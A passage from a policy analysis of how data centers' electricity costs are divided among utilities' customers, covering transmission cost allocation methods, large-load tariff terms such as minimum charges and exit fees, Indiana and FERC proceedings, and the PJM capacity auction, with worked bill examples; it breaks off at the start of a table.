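The R Street Institute sees state monopoly laws as the main obstacle to the supply commitment. It also objects that a local utility supplying a data center adds the new investment to a system in which customers share costs and risks. R Street thinks that even a separate company like GenCo leaves risk with the utility's parent, and that customers eventually pay for it through higher rates. It argues that if businesses could choose their own suppliers, the buyer and seller would bear the cost and risk of their deal.

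Utilities have answered this argument mainly by defending their own deals. NIPSCO told the Indiana commission that GenCo's investors, rather than its customers, bear the risk of serving Amazon, and that the other customers also receive credits. That defense depends on keeping Amazon's costs separate. Entergy says that its Arkansas customers will get power from Cypress while Google pays for the plant.

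R Street is right that GenCo's parent remains exposed, and Gorman raised the same concern on behalf of NIPSCO's industrial customers. But R Street overstates its case in claiming that customer choice would have "no direct or indirect effects" on regulated rates. Ohio and several other states in PJM already let businesses choose their suppliers, and data center demand has still raised the price of capacity for everyone there. Customer choice protects households if a deal between a data center and a power plant fails, but it doesn't protect them from a regional shortage.

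As a compromise that keeps its monopoly, a utility can sign a contract with a plant that the data center has chosen and charge the data center for the power. Google and the utility NV Energy designed a rate like this in Nevada for power from a new geothermal plant. This arrangement gives the company more choice over its supply but still requires the utility's cooperation and the state commission's approval.

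The opposite objection is that data centers that generate their own power contribute too little to the shared grid. Sharma Frank and Shah (2026) explain in *The Utility Math Monster Eating America's Cookies* that a large customer can pay a substantial part of the grid's fixed costs and reduce what everyone else owes. If Amazon had built its own plants in Indiana and stayed off the grid, NIPSCO's households would not be getting $82 a year.

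But losing a possible saving does not raise a household's bill. In the best case of the worked example at the start, the data center lowered a household's $135 monthly bill by $2.27. If the data center had stayed off the grid, the bill would have remained at $135. The bill would rise only if an existing customer left the grid and stopped paying toward costs that remained.

The objection is therefore strongest where the grid has spare capacity. Where the utility would have to build a lot to serve the data center, households may be safer if the company supplies its own power. They give up a possible saving but avoid the risk of paying for plants that the company later stops using.

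## Paying for lines and substations

The pledge's second commitment is to pay for the lines and substations needed to carry power to data centers. This is hardest to apply to the shared grid, where regulators decide how much of the cost households pay.

### Equipment for one customer and equipment for many

A utility can easily bill a data center for its own substation and connecting line. Network upgrades are harder to bill to one customer because, as FERC's *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) defines them, they "are integrated with and support the overall transmission system." Electricity reaches a large customer over many lines at once, so a new data center can overload a line 50 miles away. If the utility replaces that line, everyone whose power flows over it gets some benefit.

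Whether equipment counts as serving one customer or as part of the shared network depends partly on how the utility connects the data center. A short line that ends at the data center serves only the data center. If the utility instead routes an existing line through the data center's substation, other customers' power also flows through the substation, and the utility may be able to treat some of the same equipment as shared.

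According to an expert cited in *Are data centers really paying their share?* (Paullin, 2026), regional upgrades also raise questions about how to split the cost between jurisdictions.

### Dividing the cost of a shared line

Under direct assignment, the customer who makes an upgrade necessary pays for all of it. The usual "but for" test is whether the utility would have built the line without the new customer. This protects households the most and gives companies a reason to build where the grid has spare capacity. But the result can depend on who arrives first. If a line has 500 MW to spare, a data center that takes 400 MW pays nothing for upgrades, while the next one, needing only 200 MW, pays for a whole new line. Utilities also build lines in standard sizes, so later customers may get the leftover capacity free.

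Utilities usually divide much of the cost of existing plants and lines according to peak demand. This method is simpler because it requires only meter readings, but a new data center pays the same rate for the line as customers who were there for decades and didn't need it.

Sharing costs by estimated benefit falls in between. Engineers model power flows across the grid to estimate how much of the power on a line goes to each group of customers. The result depends on the model and can change as power plants open and close.

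We can compare the methods using the invented utility from the worked example at the start, whose households use 900 kWh a month. In the busiest hour, its households use 2,500 MW, other businesses 2,000 MW and the new data center 500 MW, for a total of 5,000 MW. The utility has to build a $100 million line because of the data center. In the busiest hour the line carries 400 MW, of which engineers attribute 240 MW to the data center, 100 MW to households and 60 MW to other businesses.

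| Method | Data center's share | Other businesses' share | Households' share | Added to a household's monthly bill in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct assignment | $100 million | none | none | none |
| Peak demand | $10 million | $40 million | $50 million | 43 cents |
| Estimated benefit | $60 million | $15 million | $25 million | 21 cents |
| Half by peak demand, half by benefit | $35 million | $27.5 million | $37.5 million | 32 cents |

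The last column assumes the same 40-year recovery and 7% return as the earlier substation example and leaves out taxes and upkeep. An extra 43 cents is easy to miss on a $135 bill, but 20 such lines would add about $8.50.

A data center can also reduce its share under the peak method without using much less electricity. If it ran its backup generators in the busiest hour and took only 100 MW from the grid, its share of the line would fall from $10 million to about $2.2 million, and the households' share would rise to about $54 million. This may be fair if the utility can rely on that cut and therefore builds less, but it is not fair if the utility has already built the line for the full 500 MW.

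PJM uses the half-and-half method for its larger regional lines and modeled flows alone for many lower-voltage ones, according to FERC's June order (2026). PJM divides these costs only among utilities' areas. State rules then determine how each area's share is split among customers, including households and data centers.

That second division can undo the first. Suppose PJM assigns $80 million of the cost of a $100 million line to the utility above, because that utility's new data center causes most of the flow. If the state then divides the $80 million among the utility's customers by peak demand, households pay $40 million and the data center pays $8 million. Customers other than the data center still pay most of the cost, even though PJM charged the right utility.

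### Whether a large line can have a single cause

The R Street Institute thinks the pledge's promise on power delivery, taken literally, would be fair but often unworkable. A single line can benefit millions of customers, and regulators gave up "but for" cost allocation for large projects about two decades ago. FERC instead requires costs to be "roughly commensurate" with benefits, a standard the courts have upheld. R Street thinks assigning costs directly to data centers is practical mostly where they are the main beneficiaries, such as when they hire a competing transmission company to build a local upgrade.

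This is a good argument against billing one data center for an entire regional line, but a weaker one against charging data centers more than they pay now. Direct assignment is still used elsewhere in the system. In PJM, the developer of a new power plant generally has to pay for the network upgrades its connection requires. A large customer's effect on the grid is not obviously harder to study than a large plant's.

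Consumer advocates are more worried about transmission costs whose cause nobody traces. The Illinois attorney general and others raised concerns with FERC about how large customers affect other ratepayers, particularly that those ratepayers might have to subsidize the large customers' network upgrades. State regulators want better information for the same reason. Martz, who chairs Iowa's commission, told a meeting of federal and state regulators in February that if states can't see what drives a transmission cost, "we can't assign the cost to the causer."

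Neither group needs the exact calculation that R Street considers impractical. In the example above, engineers might put the data center's share of the benefit at 50% or 70% instead of 60%. Any of those figures would show that charging it 10% is too little.

R Street would rather reduce the total cost of lines and substations. It objects most to local projects that utilities propose themselves. It says these make up more than 90% of projects and face no competition and little regulatory oversight, and it wants technology companies to use their influence to change this. Lower costs would help households under every method in the table, but would not settle how to divide the costs that remain.

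### Google's data center in Indiana

One of the clearest recent disputes over this commitment involves AES Indiana, which serves the Indianapolis area. In April 2026, the utility asked the state commission to approve a contract to supply a Google data center in Monrovia, southwest of the city. It applied under a 2025 state law on serving large new customers. In its announcement, *HEA 1007 filing ensures that Google pays for 100 percent* (2026), AES promised that Google would pay for all its own energy and any new infrastructure it required. AES also expected other customers to save more than $770 million over 15 years.

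AES Indiana said it received the commission's order on 7 October. Cassel (2026) reported in *Indiana approves AES plan to power Google data center in Monrovia* that the companies and regulators said Google would pay the full cost of the $737 million project. A consumer group was still concerned that other customers could pay for $74 million in transmission upgrades.

Indiana's utility regulator found that Google should cover at least 100% of the costs that AES Indiana would not have without it, according to New Project Media's *Indiana regulator clears AES Indiana's project to serve Google data center*. The same order approved the project's transmission upgrades.

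The commission and the consumer group could both be right. A test of incremental cost usually compares the customer's total payments with the total added cost, so Google could pass it even if AES put some network upgrades into the rates that everyone pays, as long as Google paid enough extra elsewhere. Google could also cover 100% of its incremental costs without covering all $74 million if the regulators decided that the upgrades would benefit the whole network and didn't count them as Google's cost.

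On the same assumptions as the table, the disputed $74 million investment would cost about $7 million in its first year. That would be about $13 for each of AES Indiana's roughly 530,000 customers if they shared it equally.

According to New Project Media, AES told the commission that Google would contribute about $300 million to AES's fixed costs over the contract if Google used only the minimum amount of power, and more than $770 million if its demand matched the forecast. The $770 million in savings that AES announced in April therefore seems to depend on Google using as much power as forecast. Even the lower figure averages $20 million a year over 15 years. If AES has not already subtracted the cost of the transmission upgrades from that figure, other customers could pay for all of them and still save money.

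Other customers would be better off than without Google, but Google would not have paid for every upgrade. A contract like this could meet the pledge's general commitment to protect consumers but violate its specific commitment on delivery equipment.

### Why Indiana reopened a rate increase

The commission is also re-examining a $71 million rate increase that it approved for AES Indiana on 17 June, about 37% of what the company had requested. WIBC's *IURC Approves $71 Million Rate Increase for AES Indiana* reported that customers could expect their monthly bills to rise by less than $10 within a year, and that AES could not raise its base rates again before 2030.

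Citizens Action Coalition, the consumer group that also challenged Amazon's contract with NIPSCO, asked the commission in July to reopen the case. Its main complaint about Google, set out in *IURC Grants CAC Petition for Rehearing in AES Rate Case*, was that AES denied during the rate case that a large data center customer was imminent, then asked for approval of the Google agreements after the evidence had closed. AES had also said that later proceedings could deal with any issues resulting from such a customer. The coalition also wanted the commission to consider the pending purchase of AES's parent company by a group led by the investment firm BlackRock.

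On 2 September, the commission agreed to take new evidence on both subjects. Ben Inskeep, the coalition's program director, called the decision "very unusual," according to Indiana Public Media's *IURC agrees to reconsider AES Indiana rate case following Google, BlackRock developments* (2026). The commission also granted the state consumer advocate's request to reconsider how it had weighed affordability, reliability and three other factors required by state law.

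In its order, the Indiana Utility Regulatory Commission reasoned that the Google project was relevant to AES's future revenue, investment needs, cost allocation and rates. Commissioner David Ziegner dissented, pointing out that the June rates were based on expected 2026 costs and that the data center would not be operating by the end of that year. He also thought the commission could examine the effect on other customers in the separate case about Google's contract.

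Ziegner has the better argument about households' current bills, since a data center that hasn't opened can't account for much of the June increase. The majority's argument is stronger for later years, because the June rates may no longer be appropriate if AES can't raise base rates before 2030 but Google's payments begin sooner. Reopening the case doesn't mean the commission has found that households paid any of Google's costs.

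The vote was 3–1, and the commission's membership had changed since June. News From The States reported that Governor Mike Braun, who signed the pledge in July, had appointed two members to replace commissioners who supported the increase. One of the new members, Joshua Bain, had sponsored an Indianapolis council proposal opposing AES's request. In a separate opinion, he wrote that he had consulted the commission's ethics officer and could judge the case impartially.

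The rehearing may not lower anyone's bill. *Customers could pay higher AES rate before state could possibly reverse it* (Cassel, 2026) reported in October that customers might start paying a higher rate before the commission reached a new decision.

### How much of the cost has reached other customers

There is no reliable national figure for how much other customers have paid for transmission projects that serve data centers. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a research and advocacy group, estimated in 2025 that utilities in seven PJM states were charging all customers for more than $4 billion in 2024 transmission projects for data centers. That is the construction cost, which customers will repay over decades. Data centers will pay part of it through their own rates, so households and other businesses will pay less than the full amount.

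Figures for total grid spending are easier to find but less informative about data centers. In February, PJM (2026) put the cost of fixing newly identified reliability problems on its grid at $11.84 billion. On the assumptions used above, customers would owe about $1.1 billion for this work in the first full year. But some of the work might have been needed even without new data centers.

Abe Silverman of Johns Hopkins told Latitude Media that the costs of serving data centers are hard to separate from those of serving other customers, and that utilities in PJM were already investing in the grid before the AI boom. The outlet also said that special contracts with data centers often leave out regional transmission upgrades. A utility can therefore report that a data center is paying everything its contract requires, even if other customers are paying for part of those upgrades.

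PJM publishes a list of transmission projects with the cost and main purpose of each. The purpose may be listed as "load growth", but the list does not appear to show whether that growth comes from data centers. State regulators can't easily charge a data center for an upgrade without knowing that the data center made it necessary.

### FERC's June 2026 orders

FERC tried to address this on 18 June with orders to the six regional grid operators under its jurisdiction: PJM and the operators for California, New England, New York, much of the Midwest and the central plains. These "show cause" orders gave each operator, together with the companies that own its lines, 60 days to explain why its existing rules were still fair or propose new ones. Foley & Lardner's *FERC Issues Six Tailored “Show Cause” Orders to Accelerate Large Load Interconnection* points out that the orders did not themselves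 change any rates or rules. FERC's findings so far are preliminary.

FERC suggested that the rules should apply to new commercial or industrial customers with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site, although each operator can propose its own definition. It wanted them to:

- publish the network upgrades needed for large customers, and their costs, in one searchable place
- use a standard cost recovery agreement to reduce the risk that other transmission customers will pay
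- study most requests for service within 60 to 90 days and consider cheaper alternatives to new lines
- offer new types of service to customers willing to use less power when the grid is under strain.

A cost recovery agreement commits the customer to a minimum contribution toward the transmission owner's revenue requirement, backed by financial security, according to the law firm White & Case. Suppose a utility expects a data center to bring in $8 million a year in transmission charges and invests in the grid on that basis. If the data center is smaller than planned and brings in only $3 million, it would owe another $5 million under an agreement with an $8 million minimum. FERC also wants the transmission owner to credit such payments against its revenue requirement, because otherwise the owner could collect the same cost from both the data center and other customers.

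A minimum can be too low to cover the cost of the upgrades. If they cost $12 million a year, an $8 million minimum leaves $4 million for others to pay. FERC says it wants the customer to be "ultimately responsible" for the costs, including network upgrades, but the operators and transmission owners have to write the terms that put this into practice.

Some utilities already have such agreements. Orrick's *FERC Show Cause Orders Signal Broad Reform to Large Load Interconnection Policies* (2026) cites Commissioner Judy Chang's warning that individually negotiated deals may not be enough to protect customers from unjust cost shifts. A standard agreement would at least help outsiders notice when one data center gets better terms than another.

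The customer in these agreements will often be the local utility, which buys transmission service on the data center's behalf. If the utility signs an agreement for $8 million a year and the state lets it spread the payment across all its customers' bills, households will still pay part of it. FERC hopes better cost information will help states prevent this, but it did not tell them how to divide the costs.

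In the orders, FERC also said it did not intend to disrupt agreements that large customers had negotiated or were negotiating, and that operators should allow time to finish those close to completion. This avoids changing the terms after a company has committed money to a project, but new rules may then have little effect on some of the data centers whose costs will reach household bills first.

### Where the federal cases stand

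PJM and its transmission owners asked for more time, and in August FERC (2026) paused their case for 90 days, until 16 November. PJM said it would propose ways to prevent cost shifting and make transmission costs easier to see. The transmission owners said they planned to file standard cost recovery agreements themselves because they have the exclusive right to propose changes to regional transmission rates.

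That group includes American Electric Power, Dominion, Duke, Exelon and PPL, all of which signed the pledge. Their proposals are an early indication of what they think a data center should pay for the shared grid. A minimum contribution high enough to cover the full cost of network upgrades would support the promise they endorsed in July, while a low one would leave much of that cost with their other customers, even if every data center paid what its agreement required.

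By 17 November, grid operators had begun filing their proposals. PJM wants to study large customers and new power plants together in a one-year review, according to *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC* (Howland, 2026). That is much longer than the 60 to 90 days FERC considered reasonable for studying a large customer, though PJM's review would also cover power plants. Other operators focused on flexible use of power, rules for customers that bring their own supply, and clearer information about costs.

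FERC normally has 60 days to act on proposed rate changes like these, so it could make its first decisions in January 2027. It can accept a proposal, reject it or order further proceedings. Under the August order, PJM's original case stays on hold while FERC considers any proposals that PJM and the transmission owners filed by the deadline.

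## Paying whether or not the power is used

Under the pledge's third commitment, companies will negotiate separate rates and pay them "whether they use the electricity or not." This is the pledge's main protection against stranded costs, which arise when a data center closes early or uses less power than planned.

Other customers often end up paying these costs. According to the New Mexico Public Regulation Commission's *Large Load Policy & Technical Analysis Survey* (2026), regulators typically let a utility keep a stranded cost on its books and may let it recover the money through future rates. They may first check whether the investment was prudent. That check gives households little protection, because building a substation for a customer with a signed contract can be prudent even if the customer later leaves.

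Klaus and MacCarthy cite an estimate by the research firm Sightline Climate that up to half of the large data center capacity in the 2026 pipeline might never be built. A large-load tariff addresses this risk by setting in advance what the customer owes if its plans change.

### What a minimum charge is worth

Suppose a utility builds equipment to serve one data center, the equipment costs $150 million a year, and the data center reserves 500 MW. The utility charges $25 per kilowatt per month, which covers that cost if the data center pays for everything it reserved. The utility also sells 25 million MWh a year to other customers.

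If the data center uses half its reserved capacity and pays only for what it uses, the utility collects $75 million and is $75 million short. It spreads the shortfall over its other sales:

$75 million ÷ 25 million MWh = $3 per MWh, or 0.3 cents per kWh

A household using 900 kWh a month pays $2.70 more. A minimum charge reduces that increase because the data center owes it on reserved capacity whether or not it uses that capacity. With an 85% minimum, the data center pays $127.5 million, the shortfall drops to $22.5 million, and the household pays 81 cents more.

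| Minimum charge | Data center pays per year | Shortfall | Added to a household's monthly bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 million | $75 million | $2.70 |
| 60% | $90 million | $60 million | $2.16 |
| 85% | $127.5 million | $22.5 million | $0.81 |
| 90% | $135 million | $15 million | $0.54 |
| 100% | $150 million | none | none |

Taken literally, the pledge commits the companies that signed it to the percentage in the last row. Tariffs usually set a lower percentage, which gives the customer some room for error. A utility can still fully protect its other customers by raising the price. At about $29.40 per kilowatt, an 85% minimum would bring in the whole $150 million.

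Even with a minimum payment, households can pay extra if the price is set too low. If the utility underestimates its costs and sets a price that would raise only $100 million at full use, an 85% minimum yields $85 million. Households then pay $2.34 extra, almost as much as they would with the right price and no minimum. Travis Kavulla, a former Montana utility commissioner, has suggested that Virginia's new data center rates may need further changes to reflect full costs, according to Klaus and MacCarthy.

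### The other terms of a tariff

*Large Loads* (Frick and Lam, 2025), a presentation by researchers at Berkeley Lab and the Brattle Group, lists risk mitigation separately from rate design. A data center can pay a high price for two years and still leave a large unpaid balance, so the terms below matter as much as the price.

**Size threshold.** The threshold determines which customers must accept the special terms. It should cover any customer large enough that the utility has to build something to serve it. If the threshold is too high, or applies to each building separately, a developer can split a campus into smaller accounts and stay on ordinary rates. AEP Ohio prevents this by adding together facilities at one location and new demand from affiliated companies. Thresholds ranged from 0.3 to 150 MW in the 55 tariffs and similar arrangements that Berkeley Lab and Brattle reviewed in 2026,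 according to the American Public Power Association. A 50 MW threshold may suit a utility that serves a large city, but a 20 MW customer could pose a serious risk to a small cooperative.

**Contract length.** A long contract reduces the risk that the customer leaves before paying for its equipment. The same review found that the median minimum contract was 12 years in tariffs proposed since 2025, up from five years in earlier ones. Even 12 years is short compared with the life of the equipment. Customers pay off the $100 million substation described earlier over 40 years, so a data center could complete a 12-year contract and still leave a stranded cost of $70 million. A 2025 Maryland bill would have required 20 years plus a ramp-up period, but it died in committee.

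**Ramp-up period.** Data centers install their servers in stages, so a tariff usually lets their payments grow over several years. A fixed schedule protects households against delays, because the payments rise even if the servers arrive late. It protects them less if the utility must finish all the equipment at the start. Under AEP Ohio's steps of 50%, 65%, 80% and 90%, the data center in the example would leave $172.5 million unpaid over the first four years. The utility can avoid much of that shortfall by building in stages too.

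**Collateral.** Utilities require collateral in case a customer can't pay the minimum charge. It can be cash, a bank's promise to pay or a guarantee from a parent company. It matters most when the customer is a developer's project company with few assets of its own. Many tariffs reduce or waive collateral for customers with strong credit. That is reasonable when the contract starts, but a company's finances can deteriorate over 12 years, so a tariff is weak if it doesn't require the utility to check the customer's credit again. Indiana Michigan Power recalculates the required collateral every year.

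The **exit fee** is what a customer owes for ending its contract early. Without one, the utility may have to sue to recover its losses. A fee that covers only a year or two of charges may be too low to deter a company from leaving.

Resizing rules determine how much reserved capacity a customer can give back. Dominion Energy Virginia's customers can give up 20% at no cost with three years' notice. If the data center in the example did this, an 85% minimum would apply to 400 MW instead of 500 MW, and it would pay 68% of the original $150 million. The household's extra cost would rise from 81 cents to $1.73 a month unless the utility found another use for the equipment.

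Assignment rules let another customer take over the capacity and the payments. Dominion allows a further 30% reduction if another customer does so. Households lose nothing if the new customer is as reliable as the old one, but the utility needs the right to refuse a less reliable one.

### Four sets of terms compared

AEP Ohio, Indiana Michigan Power and Dominion signed the pledge, but regulators approved their tariffs in 2025, before the pledge existed. The New Mexico survey sets out their terms, and the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *Emerging Trends in Data Center Tariff Presentation* (2025) adds AEP Ohio's exit rules. The last column of the table shows NIPSCO's contract in Indiana with a single customer, Amazon.

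| | AEP Ohio | Indiana Michigan Power | Dominion Energy Virginia | NIPSCO contract with Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | July 2025 | February 2025 | November 2025 | June 2026 |
| Applies to | Data centers above 25 MW | Any customer with at least 70 MW at one site or 150 MW in total | Customers with at least 25 MW and steady use | Amazon, up to 2,400 MW |
| Length | Up to 12 years, including ramp-up | At least 12 years after ramp-up | 14 years, including ramp-up | 15 years |
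| Ramp-up | 4 years | Up to 5 years | Up to 4 years | 2027 to the end of 2032 |
| Minimum charge | 85% | 90% | 85% for transmission and distribution, 60% for generation | Fixed charge for capacity |
| Collateral | Half of all minimum charges over the contract | 24 months of expected bills, excluding fuel | $1.5 million per MW, less up to 70% for good credit | Guarantee from Amazon's parent company |
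| Early exit | 36 months of minimum charges and three years' notice | 36 months of minimum charges | All remaining minimum charges, less any capacity another customer takes over | Settlement bars NIPSCO from charging other customers for the deal |

The contract lengths look similar, but after the longest permitted ramp-up, the customer has to pay in full for 8 years at AEP Ohio, 10 at Dominion and 12 at Indiana Michigan Power.

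The minimum charges are harder to compare. AEP Ohio and Dominion both have an 85% minimum, but AEP Ohio doesn't own power plants, so its minimum covers the grid and not generation. Dominion does own power plants, and its separate 60% minimum for generation is the lowest in the table. Dominion's minimum also excludes the cost of capacity in the PJM market. To compare tariffs despite such differences, the energy consultancy E3 (2026) calculated one standard data center's annual bill under several of them.

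Some existing customers are exempt from the new rules. Dominion's contract length, exit fee and collateral requirements apply only to customers who sign and start service from January 2027, although it already serves 450 data center customers, according to the Edison Electric Institute's *Large Load Projects and Tariffs* (2026). AEP Ohio exempted data centers that had already signed agreements unless they expand by more than 25 MW. Changing a signed contract would be unfair to the customer and perhaps unlawful, but leaving it in place means that a strict tariff does little about the data centers already on the grid.

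Ameren Missouri's terms resemble Indiana Michigan Power's. According to Lindemann (2026), in *Database of Emerging Large-Load Tariffs (DELTa)*, they apply to loads of 75 MW or more, require a 12-year contract after a ramp-up of up to five years, and let customers reduce their reserved capacity by up to 20% without charge. In Indiana, by contrast, the state commission insisted on reviewing any reduction above 20%. Amazon's option to halve its reserved capacity at NIPSCO is much looser, but it expires in March 2029, before much of the new demand arrives.

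DiGangi (2026) reported in *TVA touts $1.7B data center deal under new large-load tariff* that TVA was promoting the deal by November 2026. How well the deal protects households depends on how much of the $1.7 billion the customer would owe if it used half the power or left early, which the total does not show.

### If the company leaves in year six

Suppose the data center in the example has a 12-year contract but closes after six years, and nobody else needs the equipment, which still costs $150 million a year. In practice, the cost would decline slowly as customers paid it down. With no exit fee, other customers owe the full amount, and the household pays an extra $5.40 a month.

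If the company owes 36 months of minimum charges at 85%, the extra cost is 81 cents a month for the first three years and $5.40 a month after that. If the company owes every remaining minimum charge, as at Dominion, the extra cost stays at 81 cents a month until the contract would have ended.

| Exit fee | Company pays for years 7–12 | Other customers pay | One household pays over the six years |
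|---|---|---|---|
| None | nothing | $900 million | $389 |
| 36 months of minimum charges | $382.5 million | $517.5 million | $224 |
| All remaining minimum charges | $765 million | $135 million | $58 |

A notice requirement can be worth as much as the fee. If a company must give three years' notice and does so only when it stops using power, it pays minimum charges for those three years and then owes another 36 months of charges, which together cover all six remaining years. If it gave notice at the end of year three instead, households would be in the position shown in the middle row.

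These figures assume the company can pay. If it goes bankrupt, the utility may recover little beyond the collateral. Dominion's formula would require $750 million in collateral for a 500 MW customer, but one-fourteenth of that is released every year, so about $429 million would remain after six years. A customer with the full 70% credit reduction would then have only about $129 million in place. AEP Ohio's formula would require roughly $765 million at the start, ignoring the ramp-up. Indiana Michigan Power's would require $300 million if equipment charges were the whole bill apart from fuel.

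In a busy market, another data center might take over the equipment within months, and households would lose little. But if many AI companies cut back at once, a utility would have several empty sites and few potential customers for them, and households could lose much more. This risk is a good reason to require collateral and long-term exit fees even where demand looks unlimited.

None of the exit fees in the table covers costs after year 12. If the equipment has decades of payments left and no new customer arrives, the household starts paying $5.40 a month in year 13, whichever fee applies. To prevent that, the utility would have to collect more of the cost early, for example by making the data center pay for its own substation at the start. AEP Ohio does this for equipment that serves only one customer.

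### How many tariffs there are

The number has grown quickly. State regulators approved 29 large-load tariffs in 2025, compared with 14 in the previous seven years, Utility Dive reported. Those figures come from DELTa, a database kept by the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry nonprofit, and the NC Clean Energy Technology Center. At the end of March 2026, it contained 51 approved and 26 proposed tariffs and service rules from 60 utilities, according to the NC Clean Energy Technology Center's *U.S. Data Center Gold Rush Drives Surge in New Utility Tariffs*. By 30 June, the total had reached 104 in 37 states, according to the Smart Electric Power Alliance's *What is a Large-Load Tariff?*

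More recent counts measure different things. In September, the Edison Electric Institute found that 25 states had approved at least one such tariff and another seven had one pending. *Large-load tariffs increasingly rely on upfront payments, exit fees, ramp schedules* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the research company Halcyon was tracking 264 tariff filings by 17 August. Filings are a looser measure because a utility may file several times before one tariff is approved.

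The White House's list of signers doesn't show which of them have a large-load tariff. The nearest figure is Latitude Media's July count of 25 utilities that had adopted or proposed one. Even if each of the 104 tariffs and rules in the DELTa database belonged to a different signer, 175 of the 279 utilities and cooperatives on the White House list would have none there. The real number without one is probably higher, because some of the 104 are only proposals and some utilities have more than one. But DELTa may omit tariffs that small cooperatives' boards adopted on their own, and many cooperatives have no data center to charge.

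A large-load tariff may still lack important protections. Canary Media reported that only about a third of the 65 tariffs in a November 2025 review by the energy think tank RMI required minimum payments for a set number of years. RMI counted 37 with collateral requirements, 31 with exit fees and 12 that let customers transfer capacity. Newer tariffs tend to be stricter, but not always. According to RTO Insider's *large load tariffs*, staff at Wisconsin's utility commission warned that the data center rates proposed by We Energies, Milwaukee's main utility, could leave other customers subsidizing data centers.

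### Whether the terms are too strict or unfair

Large technology companies vigorously opposed AEP Ohio's tariff, which applies only to data centers. The industry argues more broadly that regulators should not single it out. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, the industry's trade group, described data centers as "one end user" among many sources of growing demand, according to E&E News' *Rulemakers play catch-up as data centers multiply*.

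In principle he is right. A 200 MW steel mill that closes after six years strands as much equipment as a 200 MW data center. A rule based on size is therefore easier to defend against a charge of discrimination than one based on what the building is used for. Indiana Michigan Power's tariff is based on size. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and the Data Center Coalition helped negotiate the settlement behind it, alongside consumer advocates, even though its 90% minimum is higher than Ohio's 85%. Their participation suggests that the companies can accept strict terms, at least when the same terms apply to all large customers.

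Treating data centers differently can still make sense where they cause most of the uncertainty. AEP Ohio had a queue of about 30,000 MW of possible data centers, and no other industry was asking for anything close to that. Dominion took a middle course with a tariff that applies to customers whose average use is at least 75% of their peak, which describes many data centers but could also include a factory that runs day and night.

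Strict terms also have drawbacks. Once a data center's use is below the minimum, improving its efficiency saves little on the minimum charge, so it has less reason to cut back. A company like Microsoft could easily post several hundred million dollars in collateral, and may not have to, but the requirement could stop a smaller developer from building. If a sound project goes to another state as a result, existing customers lose its contribution to fixed costs. That contribution was worth $2.27 a month to a household in the best case of the first section's worked example. A company that leaves early without an exit fee costs the household $5.40 a month here, so losing some good projects may be acceptable, depending on how likely an early exit is.

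### Contracts that outsiders cannot check

Many utilities set these terms in confidential contracts with individual customers rather than in published tariffs. The Smart Electric Power Alliance notes that publishing standard terms makes them more transparent and consistent. *Nine Ways to Address the Energy Impacts of AI Data Centers* (2026) recommends setting all rates and terms for large customers in publicly available tariffs.

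Companies have some legitimate reasons to keep their contracts secret. A contract can reveal when a company plans to expand, how much computing it expects to do and what it is willing to pay. Commission staff can usually read the full contract even when the public cannot. A special contract can also suit an unusual project better than a standard tariff.

But households have to rely on the staff's judgment, and a consumer group can't challenge a calculation it hasn't seen. The dispute over whether Google owes Entergy Arkansas $526 million or $2.1 billion shows how much readers can disagree when only part of a contract is public. A utility could avoid much of this problem by withholding the customer's business plans but publishing the minimum charge, the contract length, the exit formula and the amount of collateral. Those terms determine what other customers might have to pay. AEP Ohio, Indiana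 Michigan Power and Dominion already publish theirs, which suggests that publication doesn't make such deals impossible.

### What happened to connection requests

The best evidence comes from AEP Ohio, which stopped signing new data center agreements in 2023 because it had about 30,000 MW of expected demand. After the tariff took effect in 2025, the queue shrank to 36 formal study requests for 13,000 MW, according to Latitude Media's *The unsettled landscape of large load tariffs*. AEP Ohio told the state commission that developers had signed binding contracts for 5,642 MW, or 19% of the original figure, by 12 February 2026.

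AEP Ohio presented the decline as proof that the tariff was "working as designed." Much of the original demand was probably speculative, since developers often ask several utilities for power while planning to build only once, and asking costs little when utilities require no minimum charge or collateral. Ohio's commission had warned that other customers could face "significant rate shock" if AEP Ohio expanded its grid for data centers that never arrived. If the utility now plans for 5,642 MW instead of 30,000 MW, it risks building far less equipment that goes unused.

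The numbers don't show how many of the missing projects were real. Some developers may have taken sound projects to another utility, and others may still have been negotiating in February. The first figure counts inquiries and the last counts signed contracts, so some decline was likely under any tariff. The energy data firm Enverus found that high upfront and fixed costs appear to reduce applications more generally, Utility Dive reported, but AEP Ohio was the main example there too.

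A strict tariff may also push speculative requests toward utilities with weaker terms. If one utility protects its customers this way, a neighboring cooperative with no such tariff could receive more requests and find it harder to tell which are serious.

A paper published by NARUC suggests using the terms of large-load tariffs to improve demand forecasts. A regulator could, for example, count 500 MW almost in full if the customer has signed a 12-year contract and posted collateral, but give much less weight to 500 MW that a developer has only asked about. Better forecasts would prevent some stranded costs, because utilities would not build equipment that ends up unused. Experts told Utility Dive that it is too soon to know whether the tariffs are working as intended. Most of the contracts are still in their early years, and few if any customers have closed early, which is the situation exit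 fees are meant to cover.

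## Higher prices in shared power markets

A data center can pay every charge in its tariff and still raise other customers' bills, because those customers' utilities may buy power in the same market. The grid operator PJM runs the largest US capacity market, an auction that pays power plants to be available in a future year. The price depends on supply and demand across the region. A data center in Virginia can therefore add to a household's bill in New Jersey, where regulators have no say over the data center's contract.

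### How the auction sets a price

PJM normally holds its auction more than three years before the year in question, although the last two took place about two years ahead or less. It works like this:

1. PJM forecasts peak demand for a year that runs from June to May. It relies partly on utilities' forecasts of which data centers will have opened by then.
2. It adds a reserve for breakdowns and extreme weather, so that supply should fall short only once in ten years. For 2028/29, it needed 156,013 MW.
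3. It draws a demand curve, which sets how much it will pay at each level of supply. The scarcer the supply, the higher the price.
4. Plant owners offer capacity. PJM credits each plant only with the output it can rely on when the grid is under the most strain. Customers can also offer to cut their use.
5. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays all of them the same price, as Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026) explains.
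6. PJM bills utilities and other electricity suppliers, mostly according to their customers' demand at peak hours, and they pass the cost on.

The price is in dollars per MW per day. At $100, a household that uses 2.5 kW at the peak costs its supplier 25 cents a day, or about $91 a year.

Prices and totals in the table come from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026). The data center column gives estimates by Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor. The last column assumes that the household's supplier buys all its capacity at the auction price.

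| Year of supply | Price per MW-day | Total | Part due to data centers | Yearly cost for a 2.5 kW household |
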